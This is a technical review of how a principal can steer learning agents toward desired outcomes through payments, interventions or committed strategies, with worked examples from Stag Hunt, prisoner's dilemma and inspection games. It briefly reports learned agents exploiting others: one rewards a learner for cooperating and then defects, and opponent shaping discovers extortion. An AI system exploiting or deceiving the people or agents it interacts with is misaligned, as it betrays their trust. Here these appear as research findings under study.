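| Assumes 0.7 | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Assumes 1.0 | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Tracks a belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

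Mistaking slow learners for fast ones is disastrous, while the opposite mistake only wastes money. The belief-based plan avoids most of that waste, but it fails with 13% of the slower learners. If the two mean learning speeds are equally likely, it succeeds 93% of the time at an average cost of 8.3. Always planning for slower learners succeeds over 99% of the time and costs 9.4. A principal that cares mainly about the outcome would therefore have done better to plan for slower learners regardless of the evidence.

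This may be due more to the training than to the idea, since the best plan that uses the belief can't score worse on the objective than one that ignores it. Huang and colleagues report that training was unstable, possibly because the two candidates needed very different weights. They kept the version with the smallest gap.

### Exploring first when there are many candidates

A belief needs one probability per candidate, which soon becomes impractical. If each of ten agents can be one of three types, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 combinations. For such cases, Huang and colleagues split the run into two stages:

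1. The principal chooses payments that make it as likely as possible to identify the true rule.
2. It picks the candidate that best explains what it saw, treats that candidate as the truth, and steers the agents for the remaining rounds.

The second stage needs no history because the principal no longer doubts its answer. The principal gives up the guarantee of Pareto optimality to get a problem it can solve.

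They tested this with ten agents who each choose A or B. The principal benefits only if all ten choose A. The agents have no preference of their own, and each starts by choosing A with probability ⅓, so at first all ten choose A in about one round in 59,000. Some agents are greedy and learn more slowly when the principal pays them a lot. A greedy agent's learning rate averages 1.5 until its expected payment in a round passes a threshold of 0.25 or 0.75, then falls as the payment rises. The other agents have no threshold.

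The principal can't identify greedy agents by making small payments. An agent with a threshold of 0.25 that collects 0.2 a round behaves like an agent without a threshold, however long the principal watches. If it collects 1 a round, its average learning rate falls to 0.75 or less. Individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about ten observations would be enough to tell the two agents apart with 99% confidence.

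When the principal chose payments to reveal the types, it identified them almost perfectly after 30 rounds. With random payments between 0 and 1, it needed more than 300. The researchers then had the principal explore for 30 rounds and steer for the remaining 470. In three test cases, its steering gap and cost were close to those of a principal that knew the types from the start. A version that explored with random payments had a much larger gap, but it also had only 30 rounds to explore. The comparison therefore shows that well-chosen payments help when exploration time is short, but it doesn't test random payments with enough rounds to identify the types.

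In these experiments, the principal observed the learning rates directly. In another test, Huang and colleagues let it see only the agents' actions. Two players moved around a small grid and could chase a stag together or hares alone. Each player was a neural network with thousands of parameters, and the principal chose its payments from recordings of recent play. Without payments the players settled on hares, but when paid they learned to chase the stag. However, the principal had trained on players with the same learning rule, so the test shows that it can work without seeing the players' strategies but doesn't show that it can identify an unknown rule from behaviour.

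### Fitting a rule instead of listing candidates

A principal may have no list of candidate learning rules to start from. Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes*, fit the learning rule from a handful of observations. Their principal also knows the payoffs. It first makes small random payments and records how fast the agents' strategies change, then looks for a polynomial in the strategies and payments that reproduces those changes.

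Four or five observations would normally fit a great many polynomials. Canyakmaz and colleagues rule out most of them with two constraints. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and agents must shift towards actions that pay them more. Replicator dynamics satisfies both. If both players in the Stag Hunt hunt with probability $p$ and get a bonus $b$ for it, the rule is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)(3p - 2 + b),$$

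which is itself a polynomial, so the principal can recover it exactly.

Once the principal has fitted a learning rule, it plans payments for a short period ahead. It tries to bring the agents close to the target while keeping the payments low and steady. It makes only the first planned payment, observes the agents' actual strategies, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Frequent replanning corrects for small errors in the predicted strategies, although the fitted rule stays the same.

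In one Stag Hunt, the method needed four observations to fit the rule and then brought the players to the better equilibrium. The researchers repeated the test from 100 starting points and compared it with two other ways of fitting the rule, a small neural network that is penalised for breaking the constraints and a regression without constraints. They also ran 100 tests on matching pennies, where the target was for both players to mix evenly. The final error is the average distance from the target probability:

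| Method | Error, Stag Hunt | Cost, Stag Hunt | Error, matching pennies | Cost, matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained polynomial | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.10 | 226 |
| Neural network | 0.66 | 1,090 | 0.20 | 269 |
| Unconstrained regression | 0.78 | 1,270 | 0.28 | 3 billion |

The method also steered players to an even mix in a version of rock-paper-scissors where replicator dynamics is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to very different play later. It had 11 observations and could change the payoffs of only a few outcomes. No fitted rule could predict play far ahead, but a principal that keeps replanning needs to predict only a short way ahead.

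The players in matching pennies learned by a rule that is not a polynomial. A polynomial can approximate any smooth rule as closely as desired, and Canyakmaz and colleagues prove that this remains true with payments and approximate constraints. But the proof doesn't show that a few observations are enough to find a good approximation. Even with 50 observations in the matching pennies comparison, the players typically ended up about 0.1 away from an even mix. The mismatch between the polynomial and the players' actual rule is probably only part of the reason. Players in the Stag Hunt stay at the target by themselves, but in matching pennies play circles around it, so the principal has to keep correcting them.

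### When is probing worth its cost?

In the two-stage methods, someone must decide in advance how long to explore. In the Stag Hunt, one round of exploration was clearly worthwhile, but a second would have added nothing if the learning rate was constant. With noisy learners, each observation adds less than the one before.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, let the exploration end by itself. They study a self-driving car that has to merge or cross a junction without knowing how aggressive the other driver is. It can find out by edging forward and watching the response. The car's planner minimises its usual costs plus a penalty for remaining uncertainty, equal to a weight $\lambda$ times

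$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \text{variance}},$$

where the variance is that of its estimate of the driver's aggressiveness. The most that probing can save is the whole penalty, so the planner never accepts more than $\lambda\rho$ in extra costs for it, apart from errors in the computation. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.1, this limit falls from $0.5\lambda$ to $0.09\lambda$. The planner gradually stops probing without a separate rule that tells it when.

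This limits the losses from probing but doesn't prove that probing is worthwhile, and somebody still has to choose $\lambda$. The evidence that it helps comes from 2,880 simulated runs. A car that acted on its best guess succeeded in 78.4% and crashed in 5.6%, while the full method succeeded in 92.9% and crashed in 0.9%. Some of the difference comes from safety margins, since a cautious car that didn't probe succeeded in 86.7% and crashed in 0.5%. That car took 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for the full method, so probing seems to have helped mainly by letting the car stop being cautious sooner. The simulations assume that the driver's character stays the same during the encounter.

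A principal with no deadline can keep probing in smaller and smaller amounts. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add random changes to the payments based on their current estimate, and shrink them over time. They prove that the average loss relative to a principal that knows everything goes to zero. Their agents have unknown preferences but always play the equilibrium for the payments on offer, so the principal has no learning rule to identify. A principal that has only 500 rounds, and whose agents change as they learn, has less time to make up its losses from probing.

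### Large populations

Lists of candidates don't scale to large populations. With three types and 100 agents, there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, don't use a list. They study mean-field games, in which each agent has a negligible effect on the others and rewards depend only on how many agents do what.

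They assume that agents have low adaptive regret instead of naming possible rules. Low adaptive regret means low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds, which is stronger than the usual no-regret assumption. The consumer whose earlier lead let her ignore an offer for 400 weeks would have a regret of 40 over those weeks alone. Some simple algorithms keep adaptive regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$.

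The principal can steer such a population by paying according to how far it is from the target. Suppose people don't care whether they buy a clean good or a dirty one, half of them buy the clean one, and the government wants 80% to. For each good, the government subtracts the actual share from the target share, which gives 0.3 for clean and −0.3 for dirty. It then adds 0.3 to both so that neither payment is negative. Buyers of the clean good get 0.6 and buyers of the dirty good get nothing, and the payments shrink to zero as the clean share approaches 80%.

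The task is harder if agents move between states, such as places in a road network, and the principal doesn't know how actions lead from one state to another. It then can't tell which outcomes are possible. Widmer and colleagues have the principal assume the most favourable possibility that fits the data and steer towards the best outcome under that assumption. Either the assumption is right and the outcome is good, or the principal collects data that correct the assumption. Agents can lag behind again each time the target changes, so the principal changes it only when it has doubled its observations of some action in some state. The number of changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

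If adaptive regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the total steering gap grows as about $T^{3/4}$, so the average gap after a million rounds is about 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. The same rate holds if the agents have base rewards that the principal doesn't know, but the principal then pays heavily. It observes noisy samples of those rewards and tops up every action to the highest possible reward, which leaves the agents indifferent. If that maximum is 1, a consumer who gets 0.3 from the clean good receives about 0.7 for each clean purchase, although just over 0.4 would be enough. Widmer and colleagues compare their costs with this expensive baseline and acknowledge that cheaper baselines may exist.

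### When the true rule is not on the list

Huang and colleagues' guarantees assume that the true rule is on the list, but their paper also bounds the error when the true rule is only close to a listed one. Suppose that, in any round, the probabilities the two rules assign to what the agents do next never differ by more than $\varepsilon_0$. The expected outcome can then differ by up to $T\varepsilon_0$ times the highest possible score, and the total cost by up to $T^2\varepsilon_0$ times the highest cost per round. Over 500 rounds, an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.001 allows errors of up to half the highest possible score and half the highest possible total cost. Limiting the error in the outcome to 1% of the highest score requires an $\varepsilon_0$ of 0.00002.

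This bound is vacuous for deterministic learners. A learning rate of 0.101 is certain to produce slightly different strategies from a rate of 0.1, so $\varepsilon_0$ is 1, even though a plan for one would almost certainly work for the other in practice.

A larger mismatch can make the principal confident in the wrong learning rate. Suppose the list contains mean learning rates of 0.7 and 1.0, as in the Stag Hunt experiment, but the true mean is 0.4. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and 0.7 fits much better than 1.0. After five rounds, the principal would typically consider 0.7 more than 1,000 times as likely as 1.0. If the true mean were 0.7, the odds would typically be only about 12 to 1. The principal therefore becomes certain faster when both candidates are wrong, and then it pays too little. In the experiment, the plan that assumed a mean of 1.0 when the true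 mean was 0.7, an error of the same size, succeeded only 13% of the time.

The principal could catch this mistake by checking whether its favourite candidate fits the data. If the mean really were 0.7, the average rate over 20 rounds would almost always lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so an average of 0.4 would show that something is wrong. Neither of Huang and colleagues' procedures includes such a check, which works only for situations the principal has already tried. If greed isn't on the list and the principal explores with small payments, greedy agents will pass the check every time and then slow down when the payments rise.

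A longer list reduces the risk. It can include agents that remember the last few rounds, if the principal treats those rounds as part of the agents' current state. Huang and colleagues suggest using neural networks as candidates, since these can approximate very complicated rules. But the list then becomes so large that their exploration method is inefficient, and the faster alternatives they mention have no guarantees. Yorulmaz and Başar avoid the problem by assuming only that agents have low regret under each signal, but their method needs many more rounds.

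In simple games, the principal may not need to identify the learning rule. In the Stag Hunt, a bonus slightly above 2 makes hunting the better choice whatever the partner does. The principal can pay it until both players hunt with a probability above 2/3 and then stop. This works for any learners that keep shifting towards the better-paying action, including those with a mean rate of 0.4. However, the principal gives up control over the cost and duration, and the target must still be an equilibrium.

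## What can be done with few trials and costly interventions?

The plans in the previous section require the principal to know the agents' payoffs. A government that introduces a green tax may know neither what households gain from each good nor how they learn from experience. It may also have to pay a fixed charge for every change to the tax, and it gets only one or two attempts, so a guarantee that holds only after a million rounds is of little use. It can practise on simulated households first and hope that the practice carries over to real ones.

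### How often to intervene

The first section's example, in which a government intervenes in one week in five, comes from a small game by Banerjee and colleagues. An agent of type $u$, a number between 0 and 1, gets $u$ from the action the principal wants and $1-u$ from the alternative. The consumer in the example has $u = 0.3$, and agents with $u$ of at least ½ need no intervention. As before, an intervention adds 1 to the agent's payoff from the wanted action and subtracts 1 from the payoff from the alternative. The principal gains 1 when the agent takes the wanted action and loses 0.75 for each intervention.

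If the principal intervenes in a share $q$ of the rounds, an agent that goes by its average payoffs takes the wanted action when

$$u + q \ge (1-u) - q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge \frac{1-2u}{2}.$$

The government therefore keeps 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.85 per round with the consumer, compared with 0.25 if she can see each intervention before choosing.

If an intervention adds and subtracts $s$ instead of 1, the share becomes $(1-2u)/(2s)$. If each intervention has a fixed charge, doubling $s$ halves the cost. If the charge is proportional to $s$, the cost does not depend on $s$.

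The principal also benefits from knowing the agent's type. If all types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a principal that knows each agent's type keeps about 0.91 a round on average. A principal that must treat all agents alike does best by intervening half the time, which wins over every agent but leaves the principal with 0.625 a round.

Banerjee and colleagues trained a principal on agents of random types and then tested it on new ones, with a single practice run for each. It reached the right frequency of intervention when it could observe the agent's type. When its observations of the type contained random errors, it needed much more training, and it did worse with agents whose two payoffs were close together, because for them a small error can change whether the principal intervenes at all. A principal without the earlier training failed to adjust in one practice run, so practice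 on other agents helps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of practice itself.

### When to intervene

An agent that is still exploring is easier to influence than one that has made up its mind. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with UCB learners that choose among ten actions for 200 rounds. They compare two schedules of 20 interventions, which cost the same under a fixed charge. One intervenes in every tenth round and the other in each of the first 20 rounds. The third column of the table applies the formula for $q$ to their three examples, assuming interventions of size 1:

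| Reward from the wanted action | Reward from the agent's favourite | Share of rounds needed | Every tenth round | First 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.84 | 1% | works | works, with a higher score |
| 0.59 | 0.83 | 12% | works less well | works better |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 46% | fails | works until the agent rediscovers its favourite |

Early interventions can succeed with fewer rounds than the formula requires because they distort the agent's first estimates of the rewards. In the middle example, the interventions have size 1 and the rewards have no noise. The agent tries each action once in the first ten rounds, so the only reward it has received from its favourite is 0.83 − 1 = −0.17. It then takes the wanted action and receives 1.59 a round. When the interventions stop, the average for the wanted action falls, but it is still about 0.65 after 200 rounds. If the agent explores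 little ($\beta$ = 0.17), its exploration bonus for the favourite never grows large enough to make it try that action again. With $\beta$ = 0.67, it tries the favourite again after about 45 rounds and soon learns that it gives a higher reward.

In the last example, even the agent with $\beta$ = 0.17 returns to its favourite action after about 60 rounds. The wanted action is worth only 0.02 without interventions, so that action's average falls much further.

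This tactic is less useful against an epsilon-greedy agent, which keeps picking some actions at random. The principal has to intervene from time to time throughout the run, especially if the agent strongly prefers something else. A principal that doesn't know which kind of learner it faces therefore has to work out when to intervene as it goes.

### Payments that take effect later

It is hard to learn good timing by trial and error, because an intervention costs the principal something now and changes the agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, deal with the delay by calculating the agent's next learning step. Their principal can reward or punish two players and wants to maximise the sum of their original payoffs. It assumes that each player adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its own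 reward. If $\theta_i$ describes player $i$'s strategy and $V$ is the sum of payoffs, the principal chooses its interventions to increase

$$V(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the player's next adjustment. The interventions affect only $\Delta\theta_i$, so a principal that looked at the current value $V(\theta)$ alone would see no reason to pay anything.

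In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the sum of payoffs by 2. Each player starts by cooperating 25% of the time. At their learning rate, one episode with a bonus of 3 for cooperating, the largest they allow, raises that probability to only 25.07%. By looking ahead, the principal can tell that this increase is worth the bonus, and the increases add up over thousands of episodes.

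The principal also learned to switch from rewards to punishments. When players cooperate 25% of the time, a principal that rewards cooperation has to act a third as often as one that punishes defection. When they cooperate 99% of the time, a principal that punishes defection has to act only 1% of the time. The cost of intervening therefore fell towards zero as the players learned to cooperate.

Baumann and colleagues tested the method on three games for 4,000 episodes. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they used Chicken, in which each player would like to hold out while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. The table shows how often both players cooperated at the end:

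| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Intervention, values known exactly | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Same, then 4,000 episodes without intervention | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Intervention, values estimated from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation lasted without the principal only in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium. The last row is more relevant to a principal that doesn't know the players' objectives. When the principal had to estimate values from play, it got less cooperation and spent between 4 and 11 times as much per round. It still assumed it knew how the players learned. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring the players' strategies from their actions but leave testing this to future work.

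The party giving incentives can also be one of the players. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies a game in which two agents have to escape from a room. One must pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. Ordinary learners never escaped. Adding an action that rewards the other agent helped only in some runs, because each learner judged the reward by what happened within the same episode.

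Yang and colleagues instead equip each agent with a separate function that sets the rewards it gives the others. After each episode, the recipients update their strategies and all the agents play again. The giver then changes its function according to how its own reward depends on those updates. Pairs of these agents came close to the maximum total reward of 9, and groups of three, where two must pull the lever, came close to 8.

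In a prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate, but when one played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected. Yang and colleagues consider preventing such exploitation an open problem.

These agents need a lot of information about each other. Yang and colleagues first assume that the payer knows the recipients' strategies and how they update them. In another version, the payer estimates the strategies from actions, but it still has to see or estimate the recipients' rewards and know that they use reinforcement learning. Each update also takes two episodes of play. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses each episode twice, first to measure the effect of the last payments and then as the experience the agents learn from next. This halves the amount of play, but the payer still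 calculates its payments with a replica of the agents' update rule.

Yang and colleagues also mention that the payer incurs the cost of its payments immediately, which can lead it to cut them to zero before their effect on the other agents is large enough to measure. This problem matters a great deal when interventions are expensive.

### Influencing a learner without a model of it

A principal can avoid modelling the learning rule if it can watch the same kind of agent learn many times. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treat the other agent's whole learning process as a larger game. Each move in this larger game is a strategy for one episode of the original game, and the other agent learns from that episode before the next move. The score is the principal's total reward over all episodes, so a strategy that loses now can be worthwhile if what the other agent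 learns from it leads to higher rewards later. Standard reinforcement learning can find good moves without knowing the other agent's learning rule.

This method influences the agent through the principal's own play instead of payments. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 100 learning steps, it found a known form of extortion. The extortioner plays so that whenever the other side gains from cooperating, the extortioner gains several times as much. The learner still does better by cooperating than by refusing, so it cooperates. Two agents trained by this method cooperated with each other.

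*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) attributes this difference to the training partners. Agents trained against simple learners commonly learn to exploit them, while agents trained against each other learn to reciprocate. The method can also guide a simple learner to cooperate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a case study in which it did so in a coin-collecting game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player.

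A principal with few trials couldn't train this way on real agents, because every training run starts with fresh learners and lasts for many episodes. In the simplest games, the method also has access to the other agent's full strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out that the original version averages over a batch of plays at each step to get all the information it needs. To do the same, a government would have to watch many copies of the same household at once.

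### Preparing on simulated agents

MERMAIDE runs nearly all the trials in simulation. Its principal sees only the agent's actions and looks for a way of intervening that it can adjust quickly, rather than planning over an explicit list of learning rules.

It has two parts, both neural networks with a memory of the run so far:

- A prediction model estimates what the agent will do next from the agent's last action and the principal's last intervention.
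- An intervention policy takes in the same information and the predicted action, and chooses how much to intervene.

The model doesn't estimate the agent's rewards, because agents with different rewards can behave identically. A forecast of the agent's next action is still useful, because the principal doesn't need to pay for an intervention if the agent is about to take the wanted action anyway.

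The intervention policy learns by a method called model-agnostic meta-learning. Ordinary training looks for one policy that does well on average across the simulated agents. Meta-learning looks for a policy that does well after a small adjustment to each agent:

1. The principal plays a practice run with a simulated agent, using a shared starting policy.
2. It adjusts a copy of the policy to that agent, making the interventions that preceded high scores more likely.
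3. It plays the agent again with the adjusted copy.
4. After doing this with all the training agents, it changes the shared starting policy in whatever way would have raised the scores in step 3.

The best starting policy may seem to intervene more than necessary when judged on its own. A principal that intervenes too little in its practice run may never see the action it wants, and so get no hint of what would have worked. If it intervenes too much, it can at least see that the agent responds and try to intervene less next time.

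With a new agent, the principal repeats the first two steps once and then plays the run that counts. Only the intervention policy changes between runs. The prediction model keeps the settings it learned in simulation, although its memory lets it respond to what the new agent does.

### How well the preparation carries over

Banerjee and colleagues trained the principal on 15 simulated agents and tested it on 10 others. Each agent chose among ten actions for 200 rounds. The principal could intervene by 0, 0.5 or 1, adding that amount to the reward for the action it wanted and subtracting it from the rewards for all the others. The charge was proportional to the amount, so these experiments don't test a fixed charge per intervention.

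The score is the number of rounds in which the agent took the wanted action, minus the weighted cost of intervening. In the table, the principal had practised on agents that explored little and used the same algorithm as the test agents. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the test agents explored. Without interventions, they chose an action other than their best one 33 times in 200 rounds at the low setting and 99 times at the high one.

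| Principal | UCB, low | UCB, high | Epsilon-greedy, low | Epsilon-greedy, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 3 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Ordinary training, no prediction model | 119 | 77 | 115 | 22 |
| Meta-learning, no prediction model | 133 | 77 | 122 | 12 |
| Prediction model, ordinary training | 123 | 75 | 115 | 38 |
| MERMAIDE, no practice run | 148 | 89 | 133 | 37 |
| MERMAIDE, one practice run | 154 | 87 | 138 | 37 |
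| Knows each action in advance | 173 | 126 | 156 | 62 |

The principal in the last row intervenes only when the agent is about to take an unwanted action, much as Ma and colleagues' principal pays only when somebody deviates. No real principal could do this, but its scores show that highly exploratory agents are hard to influence even with perfect predictions. MERMAIDE gets 89% of this principal's score with UCB agents that explore little and 69% with those that explore a lot. With the more exploratory epsilon-greedy agents it gets 60%, probably because nobody can predict a random choice.

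The prediction model mattered most when the training agents were very erratic. Banerjee and colleagues also trained principals on epsilon-greedy agents that choose at random half the time. Principals without a prediction model stopped intervening and scored between 2 and 11, about the same as doing nothing. This looks like the problem that Yang and colleagues describe, in which the cost drives payments to zero before the principal can see any benefit. Principals with a prediction model and ordinary training scored between 30 and 102.

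The guarantees from earlier sections don't cover epsilon-greedy agents that never stop exploring. MERMAIDE can still influence such an agent if it was trained on similar ones. It has no guarantee for agents unlike those in training, and tests with a different learning algorithm gave mixed results.

A principal trained on epsilon-greedy agents did well with UCB agents even without a practice run, scoring from 138 with the least exploratory to 77 with the most. After training on UCB agents, MERMAIDE's scores with epsilon-greedy agents fell quickly as the agents explored more, from 103 with the least exploratory group to 67 with the next. With agents that explored more than that, it did worse than a principal with a prediction model and ordinary training, and it scored as low as 8, no better than leaving the agents alone.

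Banerjee and colleagues conclude that a principal should train on agents at least as random as those it expects to meet. This advice is sensible, but following it requires some idea of how random real agents are. Training on agents that are too random can also lower the principal's score. A principal trained on the most exploratory UCB agents scored 132 with the least exploratory ones, compared with 154 for a principal trained on agents like them.

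The scores in the table are averages over only three training runs. With UCB agents, three further runs gave somewhat lower scores, such as 144 instead of 154, but still beat the alternatives. The repeat results for epsilon-greedy agents show an average score of 133 at every level of exploration, which seems to be an error. An agent that picks at random from ten actions half the time takes the wanted one in at most 55% of rounds on average, so its score can't average more than 110 even if interventions are free.

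All these agents were simulated, and each faced the principal alone. The experiments also did not include EXP3, a no-regret algorithm designed for environments that may be hostile. Banerjee and colleagues expect it to be especially hard to predict because it keeps exploring. Ma and colleagues steered agents that used a variant of it, but their principal knew the payoffs and had thousands of rounds.

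### Practising on the real agent

The practice run requires the principal to reset the agent afterwards, so that the agent forgets everything it learned and the run that counts starts from the beginning. As Banerjee and colleagues note, this means that the principal needs a separate copy of the agent. That is realistic for some software, if its owner is willing to hand over a copy, but not for people, who would remember an earlier intervention such as last year's tax.

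Intervening early can lose its advantage when the agent remembers previous runs. In the earlier UCB example, the agent's favourite action is worth 0.83 and the wanted action is worth 0.59. After a full run without interventions, the agent has taken its favourite about 167 times and knows its value well. If 20 interventions of size 1 at the start of the next run get it to switch immediately, its average for the wanted action falls below 0.83 about 63 rounds after they stop, and it goes back to its favourite. A new agent that explored equally little would have stayed with the wanted action for the rest of the run.

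A government could practise on a few households and then apply what it learned to others like them. The experiments don't test this, because each practice run used the same agent as the run that followed.

The principal can also skip the practice run and rely on simulation alone. For a principal trained on agents that explore little, skipping it made almost no difference with epsilon-greedy agents, since the practice run never added more than 5 points to the score. With UCB agents, the practice run added up to 26 points, raising the score from 103 to 129 at the second-highest level of exploration.

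## What can the principal do if it cannot pay?

A principal that can't pay can still act through its own moves in the game or through information. For example, a city may not be able to pay restaurants to follow hygiene rules, but it can decide how often to inspect them.

### Committing to a strategy

Every week, the city chooses whether to inspect a restaurant, and the restaurant chooses whether to follow the rules. By breaking the rules, the restaurant gains 0.3 if there is no inspection and loses 0.7 if there is one. Without an inspection, the city gets 1 if the restaurant follows the rules and 0.1 if the restaurant breaks them. With an inspection, the city gets 0 because the cost of inspecting cancels the benefit.

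If the city decided afresh each week, it would never inspect, because not inspecting always gives it more. The restaurant would then cut corners, and the city would get 0.1. The city does better by committing to inspect with some probability $p$. The restaurant follows the rules if $0.7p \ge 0.3(1-p)$, which means $p \ge 0.3$. At $p = 0.3$, the city gets 0.7 a week. This is its Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to one mixed strategy that the restaurant then best-responds to.

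A city that doesn't know the restaurant's payoffs can find the threshold by binary search, announcing an inspection rate and watching how the restaurant responds. After seven announcements, the city knows the threshold is between 0.297 and 0.305. Inspecting at a rate of 0.305 then gives the city 0.695 a week.

The search is harder when the principal has more than two actions. With three, a mixed strategy is a point in a triangle. Each response by the agent is best in one region of that triangle, and straight lines separate the regions because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. If $u(i,j)$ is the agent's payoff when the principal plays $i$ and the agent plays $j$, the region for response $j$ contains every strategy $p$ with

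$$\sum_i p_i\,[u(i,j) - u(i,k)] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } k.$$

Once the principal knows the regions, it can find the best strategy in each with a linear program and pick the best of these.

In 2009, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala proposed a way to find the regions. The principal takes two strategies that produce different responses and runs a binary search along the line between them to find a boundary. A few more searches nearby show which way the boundary runs. Peng and colleagues improved the method in 2019 by keeping an outer and an inner estimate of each region and testing the corners of the outer one.

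*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) compares how many responses these methods need. In the worst case, the number for the 2009 method grows exponentially with both the number of principal's actions and the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. Peng and colleagues made the growth in bits polynomial, but their bound still grows exponentially with either the principal's or the agent's actions. They also proved that no method can avoid this exponential growth. A region can have up to $\binom{n+m}{m}$ corners, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions. That is 66 for a principal with two actions and an agent with ten, and 184,756 if both have ten. If either number is fixed, the number of responses grows only polynomially with the other.

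Bacchiocchi and colleagues also found that the 2019 method can fail or take exponentially long even in games that meet its assumptions. It picks some strategies at random without limiting their precision, so a binary search may have to separate two almost identical points. It also assumes that an indifferent agent breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm requires. Their method limits the precision and tests points slightly inside each corner, where the agent's response doesn't depend on how it breaks ties. It achieves the same bound without those assumptions.

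### What a principal that knows the payoffs can gain from a learner

A restaurant that ignores announcements and learns from experience won't respond to a new rate immediately. If the city knows the restaurant's payoffs, the city loses little from this delay in a long game. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, show that a principal can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The principal plays a fixed strategy, close to the Stackelberg one, that makes the response it wants strictly better for the learner than any other.

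At an inspection rate of 0.38, the restaurant does better by 0.08 a week if it follows the rules. If its regret is at most 100 over 10,000 weeks, it can break the rules in at most 1,250 weeks, so the city gets at least 0.55 a week on average. A higher rate would reduce violations but increase inspection costs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that no fixed strategy can avoid this trade-off in general. If regret can grow as $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as in steering with payments.

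Deng and colleagues also show that the principal can't get more than the Stackelberg value, apart from a vanishing amount, if any of these conditions holds:

- The two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number.
- The agent has no swap regret.
- The agent has only two actions.

With three actions, the principal can sometimes do much better by changing its strategy during the game. This is a version of their example, with the principal's payoff first in each cell:

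| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The principal wants to play Bottom while the agent plays Right. But if the principal commits to Bottom more than half the time, the agent prefers Middle, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the agent always takes the action that would have earned it the most so far. Deng and colleagues use "mean-based" for algorithms that nearly do this, a class that includes several common no-regret algorithms, such as EXP3. The principal plays Top for 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 5,000. At first the agent plays Left, whose total reaches 500, while Middle's falls to −5,000 and Right's stays at 0. After the principal switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 500 rounds, but Middle takes all 5,000 to catch up with Right. The agent therefore plays Right for about 4,500 rounds,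 and the principal averages 0.9 a round.

The agent ends with a total of 0. No fixed action would have earned it more, so it has no regret. It would also have earned 0 in the Stackelberg equilibrium. *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) uses the original example to argue that these learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable.

Finding the principal's best plan against a mean-based learner is still difficult. Deng and colleagues reduce it to a control problem in which the state is the agent's total payoff for each action, but don't solve it. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, ask whether any algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time.

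With several learners, the principal can no longer guarantee itself even the Stackelberg value. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the principal gets less. The principal can still guarantee a variant of the Stackelberg value, defined with the learners playing a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

### Why unknown payoffs can make steering impossible

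Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that a principal can't always reach its Stackelberg value if it doesn't know the payoffs and knows only that the agent's learning rule has no regret. Their proof uses a game much like the one between the city and the restaurant.

Suppose there are two kinds of restaurant. The cautious kind has the payoffs above. The stubborn kind gains 0.3 from cutting corners when it isn't inspected and still gains 0.1 when it is, so no inspection rate changes its behaviour. The city should inspect a cautious restaurant 30% of the time, for a payoff of 0.7. It should never inspect a stubborn one, where the most it can get is 0.1.

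If a restaurant that cuts corners every week is stubborn, each inspection lowers the city's payoff by 0.1 and achieves nothing. A city that does well against stubborn restaurants must therefore inspect this one in only a vanishing share of weeks. If a cautious restaurant also cuts corners every week, the city sees the same behaviour, so it hardly ever inspects that one either. Cutting corners is the best response to so few inspections, so the cautious restaurant has no regret, and the city gets about 0.1 a week instead of 0.7.

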